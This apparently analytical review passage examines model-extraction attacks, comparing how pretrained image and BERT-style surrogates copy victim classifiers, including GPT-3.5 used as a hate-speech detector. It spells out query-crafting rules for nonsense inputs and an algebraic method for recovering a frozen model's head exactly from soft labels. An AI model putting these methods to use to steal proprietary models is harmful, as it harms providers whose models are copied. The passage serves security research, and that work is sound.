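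To estimate where the pretrained ResNet drew level with the random one on CIFAR-10, take the centralised victim. The best surrogate trained from scratch reached 68.66%, with 25,000 queries. The pretrained one reached 63.75% with 5,000 queries and 70.94% with 10,000. On a straight line between those two points, it passes 68.66% at

$$5{,}000 + 5{,}000 \times \frac{68.66 - 63.75}{70.94 - 63.75} \approx 8{,}400$$

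queries, which makes the saving 25,000 / 8,400, or about 3.0. The same calculation gives 3.9 for the victim with five participants and 2.9 for the one with ten. The true savings may be slightly higher, because accuracy usually rises faster at the start of such an interval than at the end.

For fidelity, a pretrained start reduces the number of queries by a factor of 2.9 with the centralised victim and at least 5 with the two federated victims. Against both federated victims, the pretrained surrogate had higher fidelity with 5,000 queries than the randomly initialised one had with 25,000. The margins were only 0.15 and 0.6 points, though, and the results are noisy. One FashionMNIST surrogate's accuracy fell by half a point when its budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries.

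In their discussion, Ahamed and colleagues report that pretraining gives "approximately 12.21% higher accuracy" at 10,000 queries. This is a difference in percentage points, from 58.73% to 70.94% with the centralised victim, and the relative increase is about 21%. Their best CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 76.12% accuracy, or 0.92× that of the 82.39% victim it copied, although they write that it nearly matched a victim at 76.52%. The surrogate of the centralised victim came much closer to the victim it copied, with 75.77% against 76.22% (0.99×).

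The threefold saving also depends on comparing the pretrained ResNet with a ResNet trained from scratch, but an attacker without pretrained weights could use a different network. On CIFAR-10, the basic CNN did better than the ResNet at every budget when both started from random weights. It averaged 72.9% with 25,000 queries, and the pretrained ResNet reaches that with about 17,500, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 1.4. This comparison is rough because the two types of surrogate copied different victims, but a factor of 3 is probably too high for an attacker who would choose the best network for each start.

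### Easy tasks and large budgets

FashionMNIST is easier than CIFAR-10, and pretraining matters much less there. With 5,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet was about 3 points more accurate than the randomly initialized one, versus almost 14 on CIFAR-10. The saving, calculated in the same way at the best accuracy the random start reached, was a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Even this advantage disappears against the basic CNN, which with random weights was more accurate on average than the pretrained ResNet at every budget except 5,000, where the two were almost equal.

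A pretrained start can save hardly any queries on handwritten digits, because a random start already works well. Orekondy and colleagues started from random weights and reached 0.98× their MNIST victim's accuracy with each of four query sources, including pictures of clothes and of Japanese characters. Ahamed and colleagues also used a random start and reached at least 97% accuracy on MNIST with 5,000 queries, using either architecture.

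The gain in accuracy also shrinks as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the average advantage of the pretrained ResNet fell from almost 14 points with 5,000 queries to about 7 with 25,000. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues covered a wider range, using hard labels and CIFAR-10 images as queries. Here are their results against a ResNet-34 victim that had learned from random weights and was 93.61% accurate:

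| Queries | SimpleNet, random start | ResNet-18, pretrained start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.41% | 82.31% | 31.90 points |
| 5,000 | 72.28% | 89.11% | 16.83 points |
| 10,000 | 79.55% | 92.01% | 12.46 points |
| 20,000 | 85.15% | 93.35% | 8.20 points |
| 45,000 | 90.45% | 95.29% | 4.84 points |

The difference in accuracy falls by about 85% over this range, but the saving in queries falls more slowly. The pretrained surrogate did better with 1,000 queries than SimpleNet did with 10,000, a more than tenfold saving. It needs about 7,300 queries to match the 90.45% accuracy that SimpleNet reached with 45,000, a saving of about sixfold. Near the top of the curve, each extra point of accuracy takes thousands of queries, so a lead of 5 points can save many of them.

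This comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting weights. SimpleNet has about 5 million parameters and may be close to its limit on CIFAR-10, since it reached only 91.76% when trained on the true labels. A ResNet-18 with random weights might have done better than SimpleNet at 45,000 queries, which would reduce the saving, but it could easily have done worse at 1,000.

Pretraining made less difference to fidelity at the largest budget. With 45,000 queries, SimpleNet reached a fidelity of 91.41% and the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 93.40%. The ResNet-18 needed only about 13,000 queries to match SimpleNet's fidelity, a 3.5-fold reduction. The gap is probably small because the pretrained surrogate correctly classified some images that its victim got wrong, which lowers fidelity.

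### How much of the gain is ordinary transfer learning?

Pretrained networks learn new tasks from fewer examples whether the labels come from a victim model or from people, which is why developers fine-tune them in the first place. So even a clean comparison of two starts doesn't show that pretraining helps with copying in particular. That would take four networks at each budget: a pretrained and a random one trained on the victim's answers, and another such pair trained on true labels. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves the part that is specific to extraction:

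$$\left(A^{\text{victim}}_{\text{pretrained}} - A^{\text{victim}}_{\text{random}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{true}}_{\text{pretrained}} - A^{\text{true}}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

where $A$ is accuracy, the superscript gives the source of the labels and the subscript gives the start. None of the three ablations of starting weights includes the pair trained on true labels.

The attacker saves queries even if the whole gain from pretraining is ordinary transfer learning. But in that case, public weights make the task easier for everyone, including an honest competitor who collects and labels a few thousand photographs.

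A rough version of the control is available for one large budget. Oliynyk and colleagues used SimpleNet with random weights and ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights both as victims, which learned from true labels, and as surrogates:

| Source of labels | SimpleNet, random start | ResNet-34, pretrained start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.76% | 97.14% | 5.38 points |
| A ResNet-34 victim with a random start (45,000 queries) | 90.45% | 96.67% | 6.22 points |

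On these figures, less than 1 point of the 6-point gain is specific to extraction. The result is about the same when either of the other two victims supplies the labels. The comparison is limited because architecture and starting weights change together, and the victims may have had a few thousand more training images than the surrogates. It also uses a query budget at which pretraining matters least. There is no such check at 1,000 queries, where the gain is over 30 points.

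The Knockoff Nets supplement includes a partial control at many budgets. Orekondy and colleagues trained networks from ImageNet weights on the victims' own training images, using either the true labels or the victim's soft labels. On three of the four tasks, the two sets of labels gave comparable accuracy for the same number of images. On Diabetic5, where the classes are very unequal in size, the soft labels did better. They didn't repeat the test with random weights, so we don't know how much pretraining helps in ordinary training on true labels.

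A better start also saves data in a very different attack. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the attacker measures a chip's power consumption while it runs the victim, and uses the measurements to recover the parameters of the first few layers. The attacker then trains the remaining layers on labelled CIFAR-10 images. In all three architectures tested, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images needed to get within 1.1 points of the victim's accuracy. The starting weights here come from the victim rather than a public model, and the images have their ordinary labels.

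These findings suggest that most of the accuracy gain comes from ordinary transfer learning. They are weaker evidence about fidelity, because a network that learns the task well from any source will agree with an accurate victim most of the time.

### Newer backbones

The ablations above all use convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, which date from 2015. Attackers can now download much stronger models. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) compared a ResNet-34 surrogate with three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Two were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with 14 million images in 21,841 categories: ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. The third was a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions.

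Each surrogate had a budget of 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and received only hard labels. These are the fidelities against a CIFAR-10 victim built on ResNet-18:

| Surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.53% |
| ViT-L/16 | 73.20% |
| ViT-B/16 from CLIP | 77.12% |

The advantage was larger when the victim was also a transformer. Against an indoor-scene victim built on ViT-B/16, the ResNet-34 surrogate reached 25.44% fidelity and the ViT-L/16 surrogate reached 46.79%. Against victims built on smaller ResNets, though, the ResNet-34 surrogate sometimes did as well as the transformers or better, especially on Caltech-256 and the indoor scenes.

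These comparisons show how much an attacker gains by picking a newer model, but not which of its features produces the gain. The transformers are several times larger than ResNet-34 and had far more pretraining data. Raj and Varma also fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-34 but trained only the heads of the transformers.

Another experiment used a single architecture, ViT-B/16, with three different sets of pretrained weights. One set came from DINO, a method that learns from images without using labels, and was trained on the ordinary ImageNet images.

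| Pretrained weights | Fidelity, indoor scenes | Fidelity, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 51.49% | 61.14% |
| DINO | 57.91% | 62.19% |
| CLIP | 69.70% | 71.39% |

DINO, pretrained on about a twelfth as many images and without labels, did at least as well as ImageNet-21K, and CLIP was clearly ahead of both. But the victim and surrogate in each row had the same frozen backbone weights, so the attacker only had to learn the head. CLIP's lead could mean that it makes a better surrogate, that victims built on it are easier to copy, or both.

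Raj and Varma compared backbones at a single budget of 5,000 queries and didn't train any surrogates from random weights. At that budget, a CLIP surrogate can be a much closer copy than a ResNet-34 one, but they didn't measure how many more queries the ResNet-34 would need to match it.

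## How does the approach carry over to BERT-style language models?

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that turns text into features. Google had trained it to predict hidden words in a large body of text. Anyone could download the weights, and many developers soon built text classifiers by fine-tuning them. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) suspected that fine-tuning public weights made these classifiers easier to copy.

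Krishna and colleagues worked mainly with BERT-large, which has 24 layers and about 340 million parameters. It converts a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors, each of which depends on all the other words. To build a classifier, a developer adds a single-layer head and trains the whole network at a low learning rate. For a two-class task, the head has about 2,000 parameters, the only ones that start from random values. In the main experiments, the researchers built both the victim and the surrogate this way from the same public weights.

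They attacked victims trained for four tasks:

- SST2: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MNLI: given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.
- SQuAD 1.1: answer a question by picking out a stretch of words from a paragraph.
- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

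### Queries made of nonsense

The attacker in this study has none of the victim's training data and doesn't write sensible queries. One kind of query is a string of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary. The other is a real Wikipedia sentence or paragraph, though for SST2 and MNLI, Krishna and colleagues replaced the rarer words with random common ones.

That is enough for SST2, where the input is one sentence. The other tasks need two related pieces of text, so Krishna and colleagues added a simple rule for each. For MNLI, they made the hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three of its words at random. An invented example is the premise "river seven committee painted always north under" with the hypothesis "river copper committee painted lamp north very". For SQuAD, they drew 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" or "where" in front, and added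 a question mark. The BoolQ rule is similar but uses openings such as "is" or "does" and no question mark.

These rules made a large difference. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences for MNLI, the surrogate reached only 52.0% accuracy, because the victim almost never labeled one sentence as implying the other. When they shuffled the premise to make the hypothesis, the victim labeled most pairs as implications, and accuracy was 56.1%. Replacing three words of the premise instead produced a better mix of labels and raised accuracy to 76.0%, or 77.8% when the rarer words were also replaced. An attacker therefore needs to know what kind of input the victim was built for, which Knockoff Nets does not assume.

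### How close the copies came

In the main comparison, the attacker sends as many queries as the victim had training examples. SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "1 May 1851" and the model answers "May 1851", both words in its answer are right but one of the three correct words is missing, so the F1 is 80. Fidelity on SQuAD is the F1 score between the surrogate's answer and the victim's.

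| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia | Fidelity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% | 84.7% |

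The costs are rough estimates. Google didn't sell services for the last three tasks, so Krishna and colleagues extrapolated from its prices for simpler text analysis.

The most striking result is on SST2, where a surrogate fine-tuned only on random words reached 0.97× the victim's accuracy on real film reviews. The BoolQ result is weaker than it looks because always giving the more common answer is already 62.1% accurate. The $5 surrogate achieved only about a third of the victim's improvement over that baseline, while a surrogate trained with 50 times as many queries achieved about three-quarters.

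The SQuAD results may overstate how well Wikipedia queries work, because SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining text. The attacker's questions were nonsense, but the paragraphs were much like those the victim had trained on. Queries made of random words lack this advantage, and the SQuAD surrogate trained on them scored 7 points lower than the one trained on Wikipedia queries.

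### More queries, smaller gains

Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth of the size of the victim's training set to ten times its size. They also trained BERT-large on parts of the original training data with true labels, which shows how well a developer could do without extraction, given the same number of examples.

| Task and training data | 0.1× | 0.2× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
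|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, Wikipedia queries | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| SST2, true labels | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | | | |
| MNLI, Wikipedia queries | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| MNLI, true labels | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | | | |
| SQuAD, Wikipedia queries | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| SQuAD, random words | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
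| SQuAD, true labels | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | | | |
| BoolQ, Wikipedia queries | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| BoolQ, true labels | 63.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 76.1 | | | |

On SQuAD, doubling the budget from about 8,800 Wikipedia queries to 17,500 raises the extracted model's score by 7.2 F1 points, while doubling it from 438,000 to 876,000 adds only 1.0. If cost rises in proportion to the number of queries, each added point costs about $1.60 in the first case and $575 in the second. An attacker who will accept 84 F1 can spend about $60 in total.

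The true-label rows show that a model learns much less from a nonsense query than from a real example. An honest developer reaches 84.1 F1 with about 8,800 real questions, while the attacker needs nearly 50,000 Wikipedia queries, by linear interpolation between the reported budgets. To reach 89.0 F1, the developer needs about 44,000 questions and the attacker needs roughly 700,000 queries, 16 times as many. On MNLI, the surrogate scores 79.3% even with 3.9 million queries, while BERT-large scores 81.9% after training on 39,000 real pairs.

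So each of these queries is cheap, but they are inefficient, and someone who could collect a modest number of real labelled examples would often do better without the attack. The attack makes most sense when labels are expensive and queries are cheap.

### Hard labels

Krishna and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia attack with victims that returned only their top class. The extracted models' accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ.

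*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly small losses on three of the four classifiers copied. With hard labels, the attacker lost 0.7 points on Trustpilot reviews, 0.4 on Yelp reviews and 0.5 on news topics, but 2.6 on blog posts.

In Knockoff Nets, by contrast, hard labels cut the surrogate's accuracy by 16% to 24%. The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. The Knockoff Nets victim returned 256 probabilities, whereas a two-class soft label adds just one number to the hard label. The blog classifier has ten classes, the most of any of these text victims, and hard labels hurt the attacker most there.

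### What the surrogate learns from nonsense

A nonsense question has no right answer, so it isn't obvious why a victim's answers would teach a surrogate anything. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how much each pair's answers overlapped. The average overlap was 90.4 F1 on real questions from the development set, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries, and 41.2 on random words. Much of what a victim returns for a nonsense query therefore depends on its random seed.

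Surrogates trained on the queries where the five victims agreed most did much better than those trained on the same number of random queries, especially when there were few queries. A real attacker has only one victim and can't select queries this way, although Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement among several surrogates might work instead.

People don't see the pattern in the victim models' answers. When all five victims gave the same answer to a Wikipedia-based question, three annotators matched it exactly only 23% of the time, whereas annotators answered real SQuAD questions correctly 77% of the time. Providers can also easily recognise nonsense queries, and Krishna and colleagues used this in one of their defence tests.

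The same measurements suggest that the SQuAD surrogate wasn't an especially faithful copy. Its fidelity on real questions was 86.6 F1, lower than the 90.4 between two separately trained victims. On new Wikipedia queries its fidelity was 59.2, only about 6 points above the agreement between separate victims, even though the surrogate had been trained on queries of this type.

### Testing the pretrained start

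Krishna and colleagues ran three tests of how the attack depends on the surrogate's starting point. In one, they paired BERT-large with BERT-base, a smaller version with 12 layers:

| Victim | Surrogate | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 F1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 F1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 F1 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 F1 |

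A BERT-large surrogate did better than a BERT-base one against either victim. A BERT-base surrogate did better against a BERT-base victim than against a BERT-large one, so using the same version as the victim also seems to help. But an attacker who doesn't know which version the victim uses should choose BERT-large.

Another test used XLNet-large, a pretrained model from 2019 that beat BERT-large on many tasks. Against a BERT-large victim on SQuAD, the XLNet surrogate reached 89.2 F1 with Wikipedia queries, compared with 86.1 for a BERT-large surrogate. With random words, the scores were 80.9 and 79.1. XLNet also led by 2.2 points when both models trained on the original data with true labels, so its leads of 3.1 and 1.8 points in the attack are about what one would expect from a better model.

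All of these surrogates had pretrained weights. To see what happens without them, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialised parameters. The network still used GloVe, a public table that gives each word one fixed vector learned from a large body of text. It lacked contextual pretraining, in which a network learns to represent a word differently depending on the words around it.

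| Training inputs | Source of answers | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | True labels | 90.6 F1 | 79.6 F1 | 70.6 F1 |
| Original SQuAD | BERT-large victim | Not reported | 79.5 F1 | 70.3 F1 |
| Wikipedia queries | BERT-large victim | 86.1 F1 | 58.9 F1 | 54.0 F1 |
| Random words | BERT-large victim | 79.1 F1 | 55.9 F1 | 43.2 F1 |

QANet learned almost equally well from the victim's answers and from true labels when the questions were real, but its score dropped sharply when they were nonsense. When Wikipedia queries replaced the original inputs, QANet's score fell by 20.6 points, while BERT-large's fell by only 4.5.

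These figures allow a rough version of the four-network comparison that the image studies mostly lack. BERT-large led QANet by 27.2 points in the attack and by 11.0 points in ordinary training, which leaves

$$(86.1 - 58.9) - (90.6 - 79.6) = 16.2$$

points that ordinary transfer learning on real data doesn't account for. The source of the labels can't be the reason, since it made no difference to QANet. The more likely explanation is that a network that already represents language well can learn a task from text that looks nothing like it, while a network that has to learn about language from the same nonsense can't.

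However, BERT-large needed less than a tenth as much data as QANet to match QANet's score, both in extraction and in ordinary training. In extraction, BERT-large scored 72.4 F1 with about 8,800 Wikipedia queries, while QANet scored 58.9 with ten times as many. In ordinary training, BERT-large scored 84.1 with 8,800 real questions, while QANet scored 79.6 with all 87,599. The saving could still be much larger in one setting than in the other, but these budgets are too coarse to show it.

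In both comparisons, the models differ in more than pretraining. BERT-large has a different architecture from QANet and about 260 times as many parameters. A BERT-large with random weights would be the proper control, although it would probably learn little from 88,000 examples.

The comparison closest to a controlled test is QANet with and without GloVe, where only the word vectors change. GloVe added 9.2 points on the original inputs with the victim's answers, 4.9 on Wikipedia queries and 12.7 on random words. Pretrained word vectors clearly help, but the gain isn't consistently larger for unnatural queries. The 16-point figure could partly reflect BERT's size and architecture.

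### Stronger and multilingual surrogates

The models above date from 2018 and 2019, and stronger ones soon improved the attack. *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the random-word attack on MNLI with RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more pretraining. A RoBERTa-large surrogate reached 84.3%, or 0.93× the RoBERTa-large victim's 90.6%. The equivalent BERT-large attack had reached 76.3% against a victim at 85.8%, or 0.89×, even though it used soft labels and the RoBERTa attack used only hard ones. A smaller RoBERTa-base surrogate reached just 74.8% against the same RoBERTa-large victim, so the choice of public model made a difference of almost 10 points.

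They also started surrogates from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in about 100 languages. The victim worked only in English, and the queries were all English gibberish. The resulting surrogate scored 77.0% on an English test set, 71.5% in French, 67.6% in Chinese and 60.9% in Swahili. Guessing would give about 33%. Its ability in the other languages must have come from pretraining, because the transfer set could not have supplied it. This is unusually direct evidence that a pretrained start can give the attacker abilities the victim lacks.

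Further training on 5% of the original MNLI examples raised English accuracy a lot, to 86.2%. Keskar and colleagues don't report how the same model would score if trained on those examples alone, so it isn't clear how much the stolen answers contributed.

Gibberish queries don't always work, though. When Keskar and colleagues drew the random words from papers about COVID-19 instead of from Wikipedia, the XLM-R surrogate's score on the development set fell from 78.6% to chance.

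### Queries from the right domain

He and colleagues copied four BERT classifiers using real text from public collections, either Amazon reviews or news articles. Two of the classifiers label the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and the other two sort AG News articles and blog posts by topic. Budgets are again relative to the size of the victim's training set.

| Victim and its accuracy | Queries | 0.1× | 0.5× | 1× | 5× |
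|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 85.5% | Reviews | 80.0% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| | News | 79.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Yelp, 95.6% | Reviews | 92.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| | News | 88.2% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News, 94.5% | Reviews | 86.6% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| | News | 89.1% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Blog posts, 97.1% | Reviews | 36.8% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
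| | News | 18.0% | 32.9% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

For three of the victims, the source of the text makes a difference of a few points at most. The exception is the blog classifier, which had the smallest training set, so its 0.5× budget is only about 3,500 queries. At that budget, reviews gave a surrogate more than 50 points better than news did. With twice as many queries, the gap was 5 points. A pretrained surrogate evidently still needs relevant queries when there are few of them, but a larger budget can make up for much of the mismatch.

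*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) reports largely the same extraction results, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. It also measures how much of the test set's vocabulary appears in the queries. On each task, the query source with the higher overlap also gave the more accurate surrogate at the 1× budget. Overlap can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because on blog posts it was 47% for reviews and 45% for news, while accuracy at the 0.5× budget differed much more between the two.

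Both papers also varied the victim's architecture while keeping a BERT-base surrogate. On AG News, accuracy ranged only from 89.3% to 90.5% across six victims built on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The matching BERT-base victim gave the best result there. On Trustpilot it gave the worst, though by only a point. These differences are much smaller than those caused by choosing a poor source of queries.

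Relevance matters even more with budgets in the hundreds. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, copied BERT-base classifiers that returned hard labels. They compared random Wikipedia sentences with sentences that an automatic filter had judged relevant to the task, and from which they had removed near-duplicates. Here is the average fidelity over ten runs:

| Victim | Queries | Random sentences | Filtered sentences |
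|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| | 574 | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| SST2 | 201 | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| | 536 | 78.6% | 86.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 120 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| | 320 | 63.2% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| | 960 | 82.3% | 85.3% |

The hate-speech row shows how random queries fail. Wikipedia contains little hate speech, and Dai and colleagues found that random sampling could give one class up to 30 times as many examples as the other. With 191 random sentences, the surrogate's accuracy was 50.0% in all ten runs, which suggests it had learned to give every input the same label.

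The pretrained surrogate copied the IMDB victim more efficiently when the queries were actual film reviews. With 120 reviews from the victim's training data, it reached 75.5% fidelity, compared with 66.8% for 800 random Wikipedia sentences. Using relevant queries therefore cut the number needed to reach 66.8% fidelity by at least 85%.

### More recent copies

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, but researchers still use them as surrogates for classifiers. *HateBench* (2025) includes attacks on hate-speech detectors such as Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. Although the attackers' queries were unlike the detectors' training data, both BERT and RoBERTa surrogates closely matched the detectors' answers. A reproduction, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), also found close agreement. *HateBench* had found an advantage for RoBERTa over BERT,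 but the reproduction found it only on a newer, extended dataset, not on the original data.

The victim can also be a much larger model used as a classifier. Dai and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to detect hate speech, and trained RoBERTa-large surrogates on its answers to about 1,500 queries. The best of ten surrogates reached 79.5% accuracy and 85.4% fidelity, while GPT-3.5 itself had an accuracy of 83.3%. For a narrow task like this, the surrogate can be much smaller than the victim.

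Surrogates with high average fidelity can still disagree on individual inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* includes an experiment in which a BERT surrogate copied a BERT classifier of financial news with about 93% to 94% fidelity. The researchers then made hundreds of slightly different versions of the surrogate by randomly switching off small parts of it. With up to 3% switched off, fidelity barely changed, but on 14% to 32% of test inputs at least one version disagreed with the original surrogate. This measure is strict, since an input counts even if only one version among hundreds disagrees. Still, an attacker who ends up with one of these versions can't tell from its fidelity score which individual answers to trust.

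## Why does a pretrained start help, and must it share the victim's ancestry?

Pretraining could help an attacker for two reasons. The feature explanation is that pretrained features suit many tasks. If a backbone already detects feathers, wheels and faces, the surrogate only has to learn how those features relate to the victim's classes. The ancestry explanation is that the provider may have started from the same public weights, in which case the attacker has a model closely related to the victim before sending any queries.

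The two explanations make different predictions about an attacker who downloads a different public model from the one the victim started from. If the advantage comes from good features, any backbone of similar quality should do about as well, and it should help even against a victim that started from random weights. If the advantage comes from shared ancestry, most of it should disappear in both cases, and a provider could protect itself just by starting from weights that nobody else has.

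### When only the head is secret

Ancestry helps most when the provider never changes the public backbone. Take a ResNet-34 that classifies 200 bird species. Its backbone turns each photograph into 512 features. For each species, the head has one weight per feature plus a constant, which makes

$$200 \times (512 + 1) = 102{,}600$$

parameters, against about 21 million in the backbone. If the provider freezes the backbone and the attacker knows which one it is, the attacker already has about 99.5% of the victim's parameters.

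The attacker can calculate the rest. Write $h(x)$ for the features of input $x$. The head computes a logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$ for each class $k$, and the network converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is awkward because it involves every class at once. But it is the same for every class, so subtracting the log-probability of class 1 removes it:

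$$\log p_k - \log p_1 = (w_k - w_1)\cdot h(x) + (b_k - b_1)$$

The attacker gets the left-hand side from the victim's answer, and $h(x)$ by running the public backbone. Each class then has 513 unknowns (512 differences between weights and one between constants), and the equation is linear in them. So 513 queries are enough if their feature lists are linearly independent after a 1 is appended to each. Each query supplies one equation for each of the 199 remaining classes, so the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of classes.

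Solving the equations gives 199 × 513 = 102,087 numbers, 513 fewer than the head contains. No query could reveal the missing ones, because adding the same vector to every $w_k$ and the same constant to every $b_k$ shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker doesn't need them, since the copy is functionally equivalent to the victim without them.

With a single-feature backbone and three classes (sparrow, finch and heron), two queries are enough for the attacker to work out the victim's answer to a third photograph without sending it. Suppose the victim returns probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for a photograph with a feature value of 0, and 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for one with a value of 1. The log-ratio of finch to sparrow goes from −0.69 to −0.92, and that of heron to sparrow from −0.69 to −3.56. Extending both log-ratios linearly to a feature value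 of 2 gives −1.14 and −6.42, which correspond to probabilities of 0.757, 0.242 and 0.001 for the third photograph.

The algebraic attack only works with exact soft labels. If the victim rounds to two decimals, a reported 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, a range of 0.51 in the natural logarithm, and a reported 0.00 has no logarithm. With 200 classes, many probabilities would round to zero. Rounding to two decimals barely affected the trained surrogates in Knockoff Nets. The algebraic attack is therefore more fragile than training, though much more efficient.

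### From logistic regression to BERT

When the victim's backbone is frozen and known to the attacker, the victim is a logistic regression on features the attacker can compute. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters of logistic regressions on tabular data rather than neural network features. Extracting a two-class model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, regardless of how much data the owner had trained it on.

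With more than two classes, they treated the equations as nonlinear and found the parameters by minimising a loss. Their copy of a five-class model with 530 parameters matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs after 265 queries, and on all of them after 530. Taking differences of log-probabilities should reduce the number of queries needed to 106, each with an exact answer: one for each of the 105 features and one for the constant. For the bird classifier, the same trick reduces the number from roughly 100,000 to 513.

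Tramèr and colleagues also copied a small neural network with a hidden layer of 20 units, trained on the same data. It had about four times as many parameters as the five-class regression. After 11,125 queries, five per parameter, the match was still imperfect, at 99.96%. Hidden layers make the equations much harder to solve. A public backbone avoids this difficulty because its hidden layers are already known.

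Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, applied the log-difference method to BERT classifiers. They call the attack "grey-box" because the attacker knows the public model from which the victim descends, but not the head or the fine-tuning data. They attacked victims with frozen backbones and victims whose backbones they had fine-tuned, on the SST2 film-review task and the MNLI sentence-pair task described earlier:

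| Task and victim | Backbone | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT-small | Frozen | 70% | 513 | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned | 87% | 1,821 | 79% |
| SST2, BERT-base | Frozen | 75% | 769 | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | Frozen | 45% | About twice the number of features | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned | 77% | 3,584 | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | Frozen | 43% | About twice the number of features | 100% |
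| | Fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

In theory, one more query than there are features is always enough. BERT-small has 512 features, like ResNet-34, and the attack on SST2 needed exactly 513 queries. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, it can still help to collect extra answers and find the best fit.

The frozen victims are easy to copy exactly, but they aren't very good. On MNLI they score only 10 to 12 points above chance. A provider who wants a useful BERT classifier has to fine-tune the backbone, and then the attack no longer gives an exact copy.

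When Raj and Varma gave the victim and surrogate the same frozen ViT-B/16 backbone, 5,000 hard labels produced fidelities of only 51% to 71%. Exact soft labels for fewer than 800 suitable queries should have been enough to determine the victims' heads completely. Even when the surrogate shares the victim's exact ancestry, the attacker's success depends heavily on the kind of labels the victim returns.

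### What fine-tuning changes

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the victim's features from $h(x)$ to $h(x) + \delta(x)$. The attacker can still compute $h(x)$, but the equation gains a term:

$$\log p_k - \log p_1 = (w_k - w_1)\cdot h(x) + (b_k - b_1) + (w_k - w_1)\cdot\delta(x)$$

The attacker can't compute the last term, which varies from one input to the next. More queries don't remove it and only help the attacker find the head that works best with the old features, which may not be very good. Consistent with this, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that gains slowed once the attacker had sent about twice as many queries as there were features, and that fidelity fell from 100% as the backbone's learning rate rose.

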